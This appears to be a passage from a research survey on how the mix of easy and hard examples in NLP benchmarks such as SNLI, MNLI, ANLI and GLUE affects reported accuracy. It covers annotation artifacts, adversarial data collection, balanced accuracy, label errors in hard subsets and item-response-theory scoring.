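Writing habits become annotation artifacts when they let a model guess the label without doing the task. To measure how common artifacts are, Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. NLI requires the premise, so a classifier that found no artifacts would be right only about a third of the time. Theirs scored 67.0% on SNLI and 53.9% and 52.3% on the two parts of MNLI's test set.

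Some of those correct answers were luck. Suppose artifacts reveal the answer for a share $a$ of the examples, and the classifier guesses among three labels on the rest. On SNLI,

$$a + \frac{1-a}{3} = 0.67$$

which gives $a \approx 0.5$. By this rough estimate, artifacts give away half of SNLI, and the same calculation gives about 30% for MNLI. A stronger classifier finds more clues. RoBERTa scored 71.7% on SNLI and 61.4% on MNLI from the hypotheses alone in Cosma and colleagues' tests, which raises the estimates to 58% and 42%.

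Gururangan and colleagues then used their classifier to split each test set into an easy subset of the examples it got right and a hard subset of those it got wrong. DIIN, the best full model they tested, scored 86.5% on the whole SNLI test set, 93.4% on the easy subset and 72.7% on the hard subset. Liu and colleagues later ran newer models on the same hard subset.

| Model | Full SNLI test set | Hard subset | Drop |
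|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 84.7 | 69.4 | 15.3 |
| DIIN | 86.5 | 72.7 | 13.8 |
| BERT | 90.5 | 80.3 | 10.2 |
| RoBERTa | 91.7 | 82.7 | 9.0 |

Even DAM, the weakest of these, is right on more than two thirds of the hard subset, so none of the models depends on artifacts alone. The drop also gets smaller as the models improve. Mislabeled examples may explain part of the drop, since they are more likely to end up in the hard subset.

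FEVER has few artifacts of this kind. RoBERTa scored only 38% on it when shown only one half of each pair. Half of FEVER's examples are easy, compared with 70–75% in SNLI and MNLI, as we would expect if artifacts caused much of the surplus. But four of the eight numbers that Cosma and colleagues used for clustering came from the model that saw only the hypotheses, so examples with artifacts were always likely to be classed as easy. Three datasets are also too few to establish a trend.

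Replacing the crowdworkers with a language model doesn't seem to help. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) took classifiers trained on SNLI hypotheses and tested them on hypotheses that GPT-4 had written. A BERT classifier scored 88% on GPT-4's hypotheses and 72% on SNLI's own. GPT-4's writing apparently has some of the same patterns as the crowdworkers', and has them more consistently. This suggests that the task itself, writing one sentence to fit each label, invites shortcuts whether or not the writer is in a hurry.

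### Pairs without a majority label

Dataset builders also remove some of the most contested examples. In SNLI, a pair labeled by several people got a final label only if a majority agreed, and researchers normally skip pairs without one. The test set originally had 10,000 pairs, 176 more than the 9,824 that Cosma and colleagues used.

The 176 missing pairs have little effect on the model-based groups. If all of them belonged in the hard group, its share would rise only from 12% to 14%. They affect annotation entropy more systematically, because the majority rule removes exactly the pairs with a 2–2–1 split, which has the highest entropy that five votes can produce.

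The rule leaves in many disputed examples. Bowman and Dahl cite a finding that 20% of examples across several NLI datasets are significantly ambiguous, far more than the 2% that the rule removed from SNLI's test set.

### Simple cases in ordinary text

Some imbalance would probably remain even with careful writers and no artifacts. The best evidence is the tweets and Reddit posts in *HuCurl*, which Elgaar and Amiri had to balance. Crowdworkers' habits can't explain that imbalance, because the people posting weren't writing for a dataset. It arises perhaps because most posts about drinking or cancer are fairly clear, and only some leave it unclear whether the author is the one drinking or the one who is ill.

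The source text also affects how hard the examples are. SNLI's photo captions are short and describe visible scenes. Nie and colleagues saw this as a weakness and gave ANLI's writers passages of several sentences, because they expected longer texts to produce harder examples.

Collecting real questions from users has its own bias. Bowman and Dahl point out that the questions people ask a product depend on what they think it can do. If people don't ask a search engine questions they expect it to fail on, a dataset of search queries will have too few of those questions.

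### Datasets that lean the other way

ChaosNLI was the only dataset in *HuCurl* with balanced groups, but it isn't a natural sample of NLI. Its builders chose pairs on which the original annotators had been divided, which removed most of the easy examples before they collected 100 new votes for each pair.

In *Ling-CL*, Elgaar and Amiri infer from models' scores that two of their grammar datasets, AN-Pairs and GED, lean towards hard examples. In AN-Pairs, a model judges whether an adjective and a noun go together, and in GED it checks a sentence word by word for grammatical errors. The lean in AN-Pairs is easy to understand, since one reason for including a pair was that it typically confuses language learners.

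These exceptions suggest that a balanced or hard dataset usually needs someone to select for difficulty. ANLI and a 2025 translation competition both did so, in quite different ways.

### How ANLI's builders collected hard examples

"Adversarial NLI" paid people to write examples that a model would get wrong. A worker saw a passage and a target label, wrote a hypothesis to fit, and then saw the probability the model gave each label. If the model chose the target label, the worker tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten times in the later ones. If the model chose a different label, two other people checked the example, and a third settled any disagreement.

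Workers received a bonus for each error that the checkers confirmed. Nie and colleagues also kept every example from some workers out of the training set, so that a model couldn't do well on the test just by learning those workers' habits.

Even with these incentives, most attempts failed. Over the three rounds, the model disagreed with the writer on 18.5% of the examples, but only about half of these disagreements, or 9.5% of all examples, were confirmed as model errors. The task got harder when RoBERTa replaced BERT after the first round. The share of confirmed errors fell from 18.3% to 8.1%, and the average number of tries per passage rose from 3.4 to 6.4.

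Even people who were trying to write hard examples, and who got immediate feedback, wrote more than four that the model got right for every one it got wrong. Workers with no reason to aim for difficulty would presumably write even fewer hard examples, which helps explain why ordinary datasets contain so few.

### The 2025 translation test

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs an annual competition in which systems translate texts they haven't seen before. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes an edition designed to be harder.

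The organisers chose texts with a model that predicts translation quality from the source text alone. They scored each paragraph, averaged the scores over each document, and kept the documents with the worst average scores. People then checked the selection and removed garbled texts.

For speech, they started with about 2,700 video clips per language. They discarded 90% based on difficulty and about two thirds of the rest by hand, which left 59 to 86 clips per language. They selected news and social media posts in the same way, and limited the English news to opinion pieces because these tend to use more complex language. They didn't have enough literary text to select from, so they used it unfiltered.

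Human annotators scored the translations from 0 to 100. For each type of text, we can average the top system's score over eleven of the languages that systems translated English into. This leaves out Maasai, where even the best scores were below 20.

| Type of text | Selected for difficulty | Average score of the top system |
|---|---|---|
| Literary | No | 94.5 |
| Social media | Yes | 89.0 |
| News | Yes | 87.5 |
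| Speech | Yes | 82.8 |

The unselected texts were the easiest, which Kocmi and colleagues found surprising for literature and partly attributed to the lack of selection. But the comparison is weak evidence that selection worked. The speech texts had errors from automatic transcription, and all the English literary text came from one amateur story. Annotators who mark errors may also give a high score to a literary translation that is accurate but flat. A better test would compare selected and unselected texts of the same type.

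Even on harder texts, human translators had no general lead. Professional translations reached the top group in only 6 of the 15 language pairs that had them, while Gemini 2.5 Pro reached it in 14 of 16. Humans still led clearly in some languages, such as Icelandic, where they scored 87.5 and Gemini scored 77.6. The human translations contained some errors, so the comparison is with professionals working under ordinary conditions, not with the best possible translation.

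### The dispute over adversarial test sets

A test set made up of examples that a model got wrong may be a poor measure of progress, even though it is harder for that model. Bowman and Dahl object that a new model can do well on it by making different errors instead of fewer. Suppose model A gets 10 of 100 questions wrong, and a benchmark keeps only those 10. Model B gets 20 of the other 90 wrong. B is the worse model, but it scores 100% on the benchmark and A scores 0%.

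Nie and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. In the second and third rounds, they trained several RoBERTa models from different random seeds and picked one at random for each attempt, so that workers couldn't exploit the quirks of a single model. The models still scored about 20% on the examples from their own round, below the 33% that guessing would give. Nie and colleagues concluded that workers had found weaknesses common to that class of model.

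Their results for other models give some support to both sides. When trained on SNLI and MNLI, RoBERTa outscored BERT on one part of MNLI, 90.8% to 86.7%. But BERT outscored RoBERTa, 28.8% to 22.1%, on the third round of ANLI, which workers wrote to fool RoBERTa, and this is the distortion Bowman and Dahl describe.

But BERT was still below chance, so it shared many of RoBERTa's weaknesses. XLNet, which no round had targeted, scored only slightly higher than RoBERTa on ANLI's test set (55.1% versus 53.7%) after both were trained on ANLI and the other datasets. The choice of adversary can therefore change the ranking of models, but it doesn't explain most of ANLI's difficulty for models of that generation.

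Bowman and Dahl also object that a benchmark that keeps only the examples one model gets wrong leaves out whatever that model already does well, including skills the task requires. A later model could lose one of those skills without scoring lower. For the same reason, a low score on ANLI shows that there are hard examples a model can't handle, but not how often they occur in ordinary text.

Removing easy examples can also create new artifacts. Gururangan and colleagues give the example of the word "no", which is a strong sign of contradiction. If we delete every contradiction that contains "no", the remaining examples with the word are neutral or entailments, so it becomes a clue to those labels instead. Models can also learn real facts from easy examples, such as that a dog is an animal. Gururangan and colleagues suggest balancing the clues across labels instead of deleting the examples.

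One response is to use adversarial tests alongside ordinary ones. Nie and colleagues reported scores on SNLI and MNLI as well as ANLI, and found that adding FEVER and ANLI to the training data left RoBERTa's SNLI score unchanged at 92.6%. Bowman and Dahl would also accept occasional contests that compare how hard different systems are to fool, as long as researchers keep a conventional benchmark for regular use.

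However, a conventional benchmark with many easy examples has to be very large. According to Bowman and Dahl, a few thousand examples are enough to detect an improvement from 80% to 81%. Detecting an improvement from 98% to 98.1%, which removes the same proportion of the remaining errors, takes about a hundred times as many. SNLI's test set, with just under 10,000 examples, is large enough to detect the first improvement but far too small to detect the second.

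## How the mix of easy and hard examples sets the score

Overall accuracy is a weighted average of a model's accuracies in the difficulty groups. If group $g$ makes up a share $w_g$ of the test set and the model answers a fraction $a_g$ of it correctly, then

$$A = \sum_g w_g a_g$$

Suppose a model is right on 96% of easy examples and 60% of hard ones. If 80% of the test examples are easy, it scores $0.8 \times 96 + 0.2 \times 60 = 88.8\%$. If only half are easy, the same model scores 78.0%.

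Balanced accuracy gives each group the same weight regardless of its size, so it is 78.0% on both tests. With two groups, overall accuracy exceeds it by

$$A - A_{\text{bal}} = \left(w_{\text{easy}} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\left(a_{\text{easy}} - a_{\text{hard}}\right)$$

On the 80/20 test, this is $0.3 \times 36 = 10.8$ points. The imbalance is multiplied by the accuracy gap, so a surplus of easy examples raises the score only to the extent that the model does worse on hard ones.

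We can't work out the gap between a model's accuracy on easy and hard examples from its overall score. A model could score 88.8% by getting all the easy examples and 44% of the hard ones right, or 86% of the easy examples and all the hard ones.

SNLI gives a rough idea of how much the mix affects scores. In Gururangan and colleagues' split of its test set, about two thirds of the examples were easy. Weighting the easy and hard subsets equally gives DIIN an accuracy of 83%, about 3.5 points below its overall score. For RoBERTa, the difference is just over 2 points. Both differences are modest because there are only about twice as many easy examples as hard ones and the models do fairly well on the hard subset. A different definition of "hard" could give a larger difference.

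### Converting a score from one mix to another

If we know a model's accuracy in each group, we can calculate its score for any other mix of easy and hard examples. Mehrbakhsh, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2023) show in *Adversarial Benchmark Evaluation Rectified by Controlling for Difficulty* that this requires the two test sets to contain the same kind of example within each level of difficulty.

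They tested the idea on images, which they sorted into five difficulty groups by how often earlier models had failed on each one. They made harder versions of three datasets by adding difficult images from the same source, then trained and tested networks on them. On the harder version of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, one network scored 69.1%. Weighting its accuracy on each group by that group's share of the original mix predicted a score of 76.4% on that mix, and the actual score was 76.7%.

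Reweighting predicted the score less accurately when the added images were also balanced across classes, which changed the kind of image within each difficulty level. For a simpler network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, reweighting predicted a score of 78.8%, but the actual score was 75.0%.

This condition rules out some comparisons in NLI. ANLI's hard examples have longer premises than SNLI's, and people wrote them specifically to fool a model. They are not a sample of SNLI's hard examples, so reweighting cannot turn a score on one dataset into a score on the other.

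### How much accuracy falls on hard examples

*Benchmark Transparency* (Kovatchev and Lease, 2024) measured how much scores depend on the examples in the test set. It used 10 models for MNLI and the published answers of 125 models for SQuAD, where a system answers a question by picking words from a passage. SQuAD's main score, F1, measures how well the chosen words overlap with the correct ones.

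They ranked the examples by each of six features, including difficulty, length and annotator disagreement. For each feature, they cut the ranking into ten slices, usually of equal size, and scored every model on every slice. For comparison, they scored the models on 200 random samples, each a tenth of the dataset.

The difficulty measure compares two BERT models, one trained normally and one trained without the input, or for SQuAD without the question. An example counts as easy if the first model gives the correct answer a much higher probability than the second does. On MNLI, the second model can do little more than give each label a probability of about one third, so ranking examples by this measure is almost the same as ranking them by the first model's loss.

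| Feature | Spread of scores on SQuAD | Spread of scores on MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | 12.5 | 21.0 |
| Annotator disagreement | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| Length | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Random samples | 1.2 | 1.0 |

The spread is the standard deviation of a model's score across the slices. For example, a model that scored 95% on nine slices and 25% on the hardest one would have a spread of 21.0. Over 90% of the scores on the difficulty slices were outside the range expected from random sampling.

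Difficulty also affected how the models ranked. On both datasets, the ranking differed significantly from the usual one in 7 of the 10 difficulty slices. Two of the best SQuAD models each had an F1 of 90 on the full set, but one did better on easy questions and the other on hard ones.

The size of the MNLI spread depends partly on how difficulty was measured. Kovatchev and Lease ranked the examples by the errors of one BERT model and then tested other models, several of which are closely related to BERT and probably make many of the same errors. The spread is smaller when examples are ranked by annotator disagreement, which relies less on models. Even then, the MNLI ranking came from a model trained to predict disagreement, because the annotators' votes gave only three different values.

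The study shows that accuracy differs greatly between groups, but it doesn't measure an imbalance. The ten difficulty slices are all the same size, so a model's balanced accuracy, the plain average of its accuracies across the slices, equals its overall accuracy. The two can differ only if the rule for forming groups allows unequal sizes.

Scores on single slices also exaggerate what happens in practice, since few real test sets consist only of the hardest tenth. Kovatchev and Lease made a more realistic comparison, between topics or sources within each dataset. When they assumed that a model's score would stay the same on the new material, their average error was 5.9 points on SQuAD and 2.1 on MNLI. Accounting for differences in the six features reduced these errors to 4.1 and 0.9. Difficulty was the most useful feature for MNLI and the second most useful for SQuAD, after annotator disagreement.

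### Balanced accuracy in *Ling-CL*

In *Ling-CL*, Elgaar and Amiri argued that an excess of easy examples can make a model's performance look unrealistically high. As a remedy, they proposed balanced accuracy over difficulty groups, which they said reveals "great weaknesses" in models on tasks that had seemed almost solved, such as NLI.

One study trained RoBERTa on seven datasets with 14 training methods, including several curricula and ordinary training. It reported scores overall, balanced across groups of examples based on word rarity, and balanced across groups based on loss. On SNLI, the 14 methods scored between 89.8% and 90.6% overall, but between 74.4% and 83.6% when balanced by word rarity.

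The results for ordinary training show how the datasets differ. The number after each ± is the spread between repeated runs.

| Dataset | Task | Overall | Balanced by word rarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | NLI | 90.4 ± 0.17 | 83.3 ± 8.42 |
| ANLI | NLI | 51.4 ± 0.06 | 51.7 ± 8.21 |
| RTE | Entailment | 81.4 ± 0.77 | 70.0 ± 0.45 |
| SST-2 | Positive or negative sentiment | 94.9 ± 0.10 | 83.7 ± 8.22 |
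| CoLA | Whether a sentence is grammatical | 64.1 ± 0.42 | 57.0 ± 0.22 |
| AN-Pairs | Adjective–noun pairs | 71.9 ± 2.08 | 82.1 ± 0.51 |
| GED | Finding grammatical errors | 72.0 ± 0.40 | 74.0 ± 0.14 |

CoLA and GED use measures other than accuracy, but higher is still better. Elgaar and Amiri took the steady score on ANLI as a sign of that dataset's quality, and the higher scores on AN-Pairs and GED as a sign that hard examples are more common in those datasets. The score fell on CoLA, which, like GED, tests grammar.

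The drop on SNLI is surprising because Toborek and colleagues found almost no correlation between word rarity and difficulty on that dataset. If rare words barely affect difficulty, giving more weight to examples with rare words shouldn't lower a model's score by 7 to 15 points.

The overall SNLI scores vary by less than 0.4 points between runs. After balancing, 7 of the 14 methods have a spread of more than 8 points, while the other 7 have a spread of about half a point or less. The likely explanation for the large spreads is that a group has hardly any examples in it. Elgaar and Amiri used at least two runs per experiment. If they used exactly two, a score of 83.3 ± 8.42 means that one run scored about 75% and the other about 92%. The gap between them is 16.8 points, almost exactly one sixth of 100, and the other six methods with a large spread have gaps of 16.7 to 17.4 points.

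We would expect this if there were six groups, one with perhaps a single example. Suppose the model scores 90% on each of the other five.

- If it gets the sixth group wrong, the mean is $(5 \times 90 + 0)/6 = 75.0\%$.
- If it gets the sixth group right, the mean is $(5 \times 90 + 100)/6 = 91.7\%$.

The seven methods with a small spread all score between 74.4% and 75.2%, as they would if both runs got the sixth group wrong. The other seven score between 82.6% and 83.6%, about halfway between the scores for getting that group wrong and getting it right. The whole drop on SNLI may therefore come from one or two unusual sentence pairs.

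The appendix to *Ling-CL* gives the full results but doesn't explain how Elgaar and Amiri formed the groups. The only clue is a footnote about a different step, choosing language features. For that step, they divided the data with a standard function from the NumPy software library, which makes ten equal-width intervals by default. Such intervals often leave very few examples at the extremes, and if four of the ten were empty, six groups would remain.

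ANLI's apparent stability has the same problem. If there were two runs, 51.7 ± 8.21 means that one scored about 43% and the other about 60%, with an average that happens to be close to the overall score. Across all methods, ANLI scores range from 48.5% to 52.7% overall and from 39.5% to 60.9% after balancing. The rises on AN-Pairs and GED vary much less between runs, but a tiny group that the model always gets right would also produce a stable rise.

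Balancing by loss gives even lower scores. For most methods, SNLI accuracy is between 26% and 35%, about what a model would get by guessing. This is mostly because loss is a circular measure of difficulty. Examples with a very high average loss are ones that a similar model kept getting wrong, so if several of the groups consist of such examples, the mean has to be low. The table of these results may contain a copying error, since ordinary training and another method have exactly the same scores and spreads on four of the seven datasets.

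*Ling-CL* therefore provides little evidence that SNLI scores are inflated. A clearer test would report the number of examples in each group and merge groups too small to give a stable accuracy.

### Why *HuCurl*'s balanced datasets don't settle it

*HuCurl* compares full datasets with difficulty-balanced versions of about 2,000 examples each. With ordinary training, accuracy was lower on the balanced versions of all three datasets.

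| Dataset | Full version | Balanced version | Training examples in the full version |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 87.9 | 79.4 | about 39,000 |
| Tweets | 78.6 | 76.4 | 5,400 |
| Reddit posts | 73.3 | 70.8 | 2,200 |

The largest drop, 8.5 points, is on SNLI, which also lost by far the most training data. Its balanced version is about one twentieth the size of the full one.

Another result in *HuCurl* suggests that a small training set alone can cause such a drop. Elgaar and Amiri trained the same type of model on about 1,500 ChaosNLI examples and tested it on SNLI's ordinary test set, where it scored 76.2%. That is lower than the 79.4% on balanced SNLI, even though the ordinary test set had its usual surplus of easy examples. The comparison is imperfect because ChaosNLI consists of pairs the original annotators disagreed on, which may be harder to learn from.

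Difficulty could explain more of the drop on the Reddit posts, where accuracy fell by 2.5 points with a much smaller loss of training data. However, the paper doesn't make clear whether the balanced versions changed the test examples or only the training examples. If the test set stayed the same, test imbalance can't have caused the drop.

Two experiments would separate the effects of imbalance in the test set and in the training set. For the test set, researchers could train one model on the full data and calculate its accuracy on each difficulty group. For the training set, they could train one model on 2,000 examples balanced by difficulty and another on 2,000 random examples, then compare their scores on the same test set.

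### No mix is correct for every purpose

Even when calculated carefully, balanced accuracy shows only how a model would do if every group were equally common, and there is usually no reason to think they are. If most of the sentences a system will process in use are simple, a mostly easy test set predicts its error rate better than a balanced one.

Mehrbakhsh and colleagues make this point with self-driving cars. To estimate how well a car will do on the journeys people take, we should test it on those journeys in the same proportions. Adding difficult journeys helps engineers find faults, but it makes the average score a poor estimate of everyday performance.

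A benchmark for language understanding has no such natural reference. SNLI's mix of easy and hard examples comes from the habits of the people who wrote its hypotheses, and nobody chose that mix to match a real use. So in the running example, the 80/20 score of 88.8% is no better a measure of the model's true ability than the 50/50 score of 78.0%.

Because balanced accuracy weights groups equally, it also depends on how many groups there are. If we split the easy 80% into "very easy" and "fairly easy", and the model scores 96% on both, its balanced accuracy rises from 78% to $(96 + 96 + 60)/3 = 84\%$, even though the model and the test examples are the same.

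Small groups also make the score less precise. If only 20 of a test's 1,000 examples are hard, one more correct answer on a hard example raises overall accuracy by 0.1 points, but it raises balanced accuracy over the easy and hard groups by 2.5 points.

Researchers can avoid choosing weights by reporting accuracy at each level of difficulty. Mehrbakhsh and colleagues recommend plotting these accuracies as a curve whenever a test set has been made harder on purpose. If a single number is needed in that situation, they prefer the area under the curve to ordinary accuracy. But the area gives equal weight to equal stretches of the difficulty scale, so using it still involves a choice of weights.

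### Hard groups collect wrong labels

Sorting by model errors puts mislabeled examples in the hard group along with difficult ones, and balanced accuracy then gives that group extra weight.

In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) measured this on ImageNet, a large set of photographs whose 50,000 validation images people have relabeled twice. According to the more thorough relabeling, 11.1% of the original labels are wrong. The share is much higher among images that models misclassify.

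- One widely used network misclassifies about a quarter of the images, and 28% of those have a wrong label.
- All 66 classifiers in the main analysis misclassify 1,892 images, and 61% of those have a wrong label.

Only 11% of the images that every classifier missed were clearly hard, meaning that they had one labeled object and a correct label, and no model named the object. The exact rates depend on who did the relabeling. In the other relabeling, 69% of the labels in this group were wrong, and the two relabelings match on whether a label is right for 86% of images.

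Weighting the easy and hard groups equally magnifies the effect of label errors, as these figures show. The hard group here is the quarter of images that the single network misses. A flawless classifier would be marked wrong on every mislabeled image, so it would score about 89% overall. It would score 72% on the hard group and about 94% on the rest, a gap due entirely to label errors, and its balanced accuracy would be 83%.

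Studies of language models have found the same problem. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), Ansari, Sun and colleagues asked physicists to examine questions on which every attempt by the language model GPT-5.6-Sol had been marked wrong. On three benchmarks drawn from public sources, the model had made a real mistake in only four of the 152 cases. The other 148 were due to faulty questions, faulty reference answers or grading errors.

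Medical questions may have similar faults. In *From Small to Large* (2026), twelve models missed the same 107 questions. Of the three examples printed in the paper, one refers to a missing figure and another has a garbled correct answer. No independent clinician has reviewed the questions, so some of the 107 may simply be difficult.

In NLI, the problem is often a disputed label rather than a clearly wrong one. *MERGE* (2025) reports that every model tested missed the same 16 SNLI pairs and 14 MNLI pairs, and that annotators' labels varied widely on 66% of these. In one pair, the premise has a man and a woman signing copies of books, and the hypothesis has two people signing their latest novel. Three of five annotators chose entailment, presumably because people usually sign books they wrote. But nothing in the premise indicates that the book is a novel or their latest, so neutral is also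 reasonable.

Label errors also occur outside the hardest examples. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) found annotation errors in about 42.5% of the validation examples in FOLIO, a dataset of logical inference problems. Scoring language models against the corrected answers raised their accuracy by 11 to 23 points.

Human checking can keep wrong labels from accumulating in a set of hard examples. For ImageNet-A, people selected the clear images from those a network had misclassified. Guo estimates that 10% of ImageNet-A's labels are wrong, about the same as in ImageNet as a whole. People also confirmed each model error in ANLI before it entered the test sets, so ANLI's difficulty is less likely to come from wrong labels than the difficulty of an unchecked hard subset is.

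In the running example, if 20% of the hard examples have wrong labels and the model is marked wrong on all of them, its 60% score on the hard group corresponds to 75% on the hard examples with correct labels. If all the easy labels are correct, the real gap between easy and hard examples would then be 21 points instead of 36.

### Scoring ability instead of accuracy

With item response theory, researchers don't have to choose weights for the groups, because in principle the estimate of a model's ability doesn't depend on the mix of questions.

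With the one-parameter formula, we can set the difficulty of every easy example in the running example to 0. A model with an ability of 3.18 then gets 96% of the easy examples right and 60% of the hard ones, which have a difficulty of 2.77. Its accuracy is 88.8% on the 80/20 test and 78.0% on the 50/50 test, even though its ability is the same on both.

This doesn't mean that hard questions earn more credit. In the two-parameter version, the best-fitting ability $\theta$ satisfies

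$$\sum_i a_i u_i = \sum_i a_i P_i(\theta)$$

where $a_i$ is the question's discrimination, $P_i(\theta)$ is the predicted probability of a correct answer, and $u_i$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The model's answers enter only on the left, where their weights are the discriminations. If two models take the same test and all questions have the same discrimination, the models get the same ability whenever they have the same number of correct answers, even if one succeeds mostly on easy questions and the other on hard ones.

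Ability scores therefore tend to rank models much as accuracy does when all the models answer the same questions. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) tested language models on exam questions in several languages and found an average correlation of 0.996 between ability and accuracy within a set of questions. The benefit of ability scores was in comparing results from different sets, where a difference in accuracy could reflect easier questions instead of better models.

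Difficulty has a larger role in adaptive testing, where each model gets different questions. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, estimated the difficulty and discrimination of the questions in six benchmarks from the results of 102 language models. Their method, Fluid Benchmarking, then tests a new model one question at a time. After each answer it updates the ability estimate and picks the unused question with the highest information,

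$$I_i(\theta) = a_i^2\, P_i(\theta)\left(1 - P_i(\theta)\right)$$

A question gives the most information about a model when the model has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. If all questions have a discrimination of 1, the information for the model in the running example is $0.96 \times 0.04 = 0.04$ on an easy question and $0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.24$ on a hard one. One hard question gives about as much information about this model as six easy ones, so the test would skip most of the surplus easy questions.

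Hofmann and colleagues tested Fluid Benchmarking on six models at many points in their training. To check validity, they used a model's score on one benchmark to predict its rank on another that tests a similar skill. With ten questions per benchmark, predictions from accuracy on random questions were off by 20.0 ranks on average, and those from Fluid Benchmarking by 10.1. Predictions from ability scores on random questions were off by 14.1, so both the scoring and the choice of questions helped. With 500 questions, the average errors for accuracy and Fluid Benchmarking differed by only 0.8 ranks.

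The method also detected progress that easy questions can hide. During the last 30% of one model's training, its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, stayed roughly level while the method's estimate of its ability kept rising.

Later studies have mostly used adaptive testing to save time and money. *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that an adaptive medical test ranked models in the same order as a full bank of 2,815 questions. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) extends the approach to tasks with graded scores and stops testing once the ranking is statistically clear. Its method used 32% fewer questions than an adaptive test of fixed length. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) uses the same rule to choose questions for safety tests. Reproducing the full test's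 ranking with fewer questions is useful, but any faults in the full test carry over.

A single ability score still leaves out some of what a breakdown by difficulty would show. The two SQuAD models with equal scores but different strengths could receive almost the same ability score, and a user who cares mainly about hard questions would want to know which model does better on them.

Adaptive testing can avoid many mislabeled questions because they tend to have low discrimination. Strong models often fail them, while weaker ones happen to get them "right". On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, Hofmann and colleagues found an average of 0.01 mislabeled questions per 100 with Fluid Benchmarking and 0.75 with random selection.

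This protection may be weaker for the strongest models. The method can't measure how difficult a question is if none of the original models solved it, so all such questions get about the same maximum difficulty. A new model that beats the original ones will soon reach these questions. The evidence from ImageNet and physics suggests that many of them are faulty, so someone needs to check them before they determine a model's score.

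## Whether the imbalance explains human-level scores

People and models take the same test, so a surplus of easy examples raises both scores. To see what it does to the gap between them, let $h_g$ be human accuracy in difficulty group $g$ and $m_g$ the model's accuracy in the same group. Each overall score is a weighted sum over the groups, with the same weights $w_g$, and subtracting one from the other gives

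$$H - M = \sum_g w_g\,(h_g - m_g)$$

The human lead is therefore the average of people's leads in the separate groups, weighted by group size.

In the running example, the model gets 96% of easy examples right and 60% of hard ones. Suppose people also get 96% of the easy examples right, but 80% of the hard ones.

| Mix of easy and hard | People | Model | Human lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80/20 | 92.8 | 88.8 | 4.0 |
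| 50/50 | 88.0 | 78.0 | 10.0 |

People lead by 20 points on hard examples in both rows. This contributes 4 points to their overall lead on the 80/20 test, and would contribute less than 1 point on a test with fewer than 5% hard examples.

A mostly easy test can make a model look almost as good as people, but it can't put the model ahead if people score higher on every group of examples, easy or hard, because the overall score is a weighted average of the group scores. On GLUE, the best model passed the human baseline in 2019 by 88.4 to 87.1. Easy examples alone can't explain that result, because the model must have outscored the human testers on at least one group of examples.

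The exception is when people and the model take different tests. If people took the 50/50 test and the model took the 80/20 test, the model would score higher, 88.8 to 88.0, without being better in either group. This matters in practice because human baselines usually come from a small sample of the test set. A random sample has the same mix as the full set on average, but any one sample may differ.

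### Where people's lead lies

The suggestion also requires people to outperform models by more on hard examples than on easy ones. Nangia and Bowman's study of GLUE has some of the few published scores for both people and a model on the same groups of examples. They took the majority vote of five crowdworkers as the human answer, then scored people and BERT again on only the examples where all five had agreed. These examples are the easiest group, as measured by annotation entropy. The table gives the human score minus BERT's.

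| Task | All examples | Unanimous examples |
|---|---|---|
| CoLA (grammar) | 5.9 | 14.4 |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | −4.6 | 1.3 |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | −8.9 | −3.1 |
| MNLI, genres seen in training | 5.3 | 2.1 |
| MNLI, new genres | 6.9 | 8.4 |
| QNLI (matching answers to questions) | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| RTE (entailment) | 23.5 | 24.4 |
| WNLI (pronouns) | 30.8 | 38.2 |
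| GLUE average | 6.6 | 10.2 |

On average, people's lead is larger on the easy group than on the whole test, so it must be smaller on the disputed examples. That is the reverse of what Elgaar and Amiri's suggestion needs. In this table, only SST-2 and the first part of MNLI fit the suggestion. (The average also includes STS-B, a similarity task with two measures that moved in opposite directions.)

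But this comparison favours people on the easy group, because the same five votes were used to sort the examples and to supply the human answers. The majority answer is usually right when all five people agree and more often wrong when they split. A fair comparison needs difficulty groups based on votes from people whose answers aren't being scored.

### ChaosNLI

*What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020) introduced ChaosNLI, a dataset with 100 new votes for each of 1,514 pairs from SNLI and 1,599 from MNLI. The official labels of these pairs had only three of the original five votes. The pairs make up about 15% of the SNLI development set and 16% of the MNLI one. ChaosNLI also relabels the whole development set of αNLI, the task of choosing the likelier of two explanations for how a story got from its beginning to its end.

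They screened the annotators strictly. New workers had to get five easy examples right, and about 40% of those who tried the SNLI and MNLI task failed. After that, one example in ten was a check with a known answer, and anyone who scored below 75% on these could not continue. Zhou, Nie and Bansal later checked 100 of the MNLI pairs by hand in *Distributed NLI* (2021), looking for votes that would be wrong on almost any reading. Only four pairs had more than ten such votes out of 100, so most of the disagreement is real.

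One premise describes a person gliding at sunrise with a huge parachute, and the hypothesis is that the person "is falling to safety with the parachute". Fifty annotators chose entailment and fifty chose neutral.

Nie, Zhou and Bansal tested nine models, including versions of BERT and RoBERTa, and grouped the examples by the entropy of the new votes, which measures how much people disagreed. Accuracy fell from about 90% where people agreed most to about 50% where they agreed least. In the most disputed group, some models scored below a baseline that always gives the most common label.

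This steep drop isn't evidence that people do better, because individual people's accuracy also falls with agreement, by definition. An answer counts as correct if it matches the majority label, so if 55 of 100 annotators choose neutral and 45 choose entailment, a randomly chosen annotator is scored as correct 55% of the time.

*Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) describes an ideal classifier that gives each label a probability equal to its share of a pair's 100 votes. The classifier always picks the majority label, so its accuracy is 100%. Its average confidence on the SNLI pairs was 25 points lower, so the majority label had 75% of the votes on average. A randomly chosen annotator would therefore score about 75%, and the paper's RoBERTa model scored 74%.

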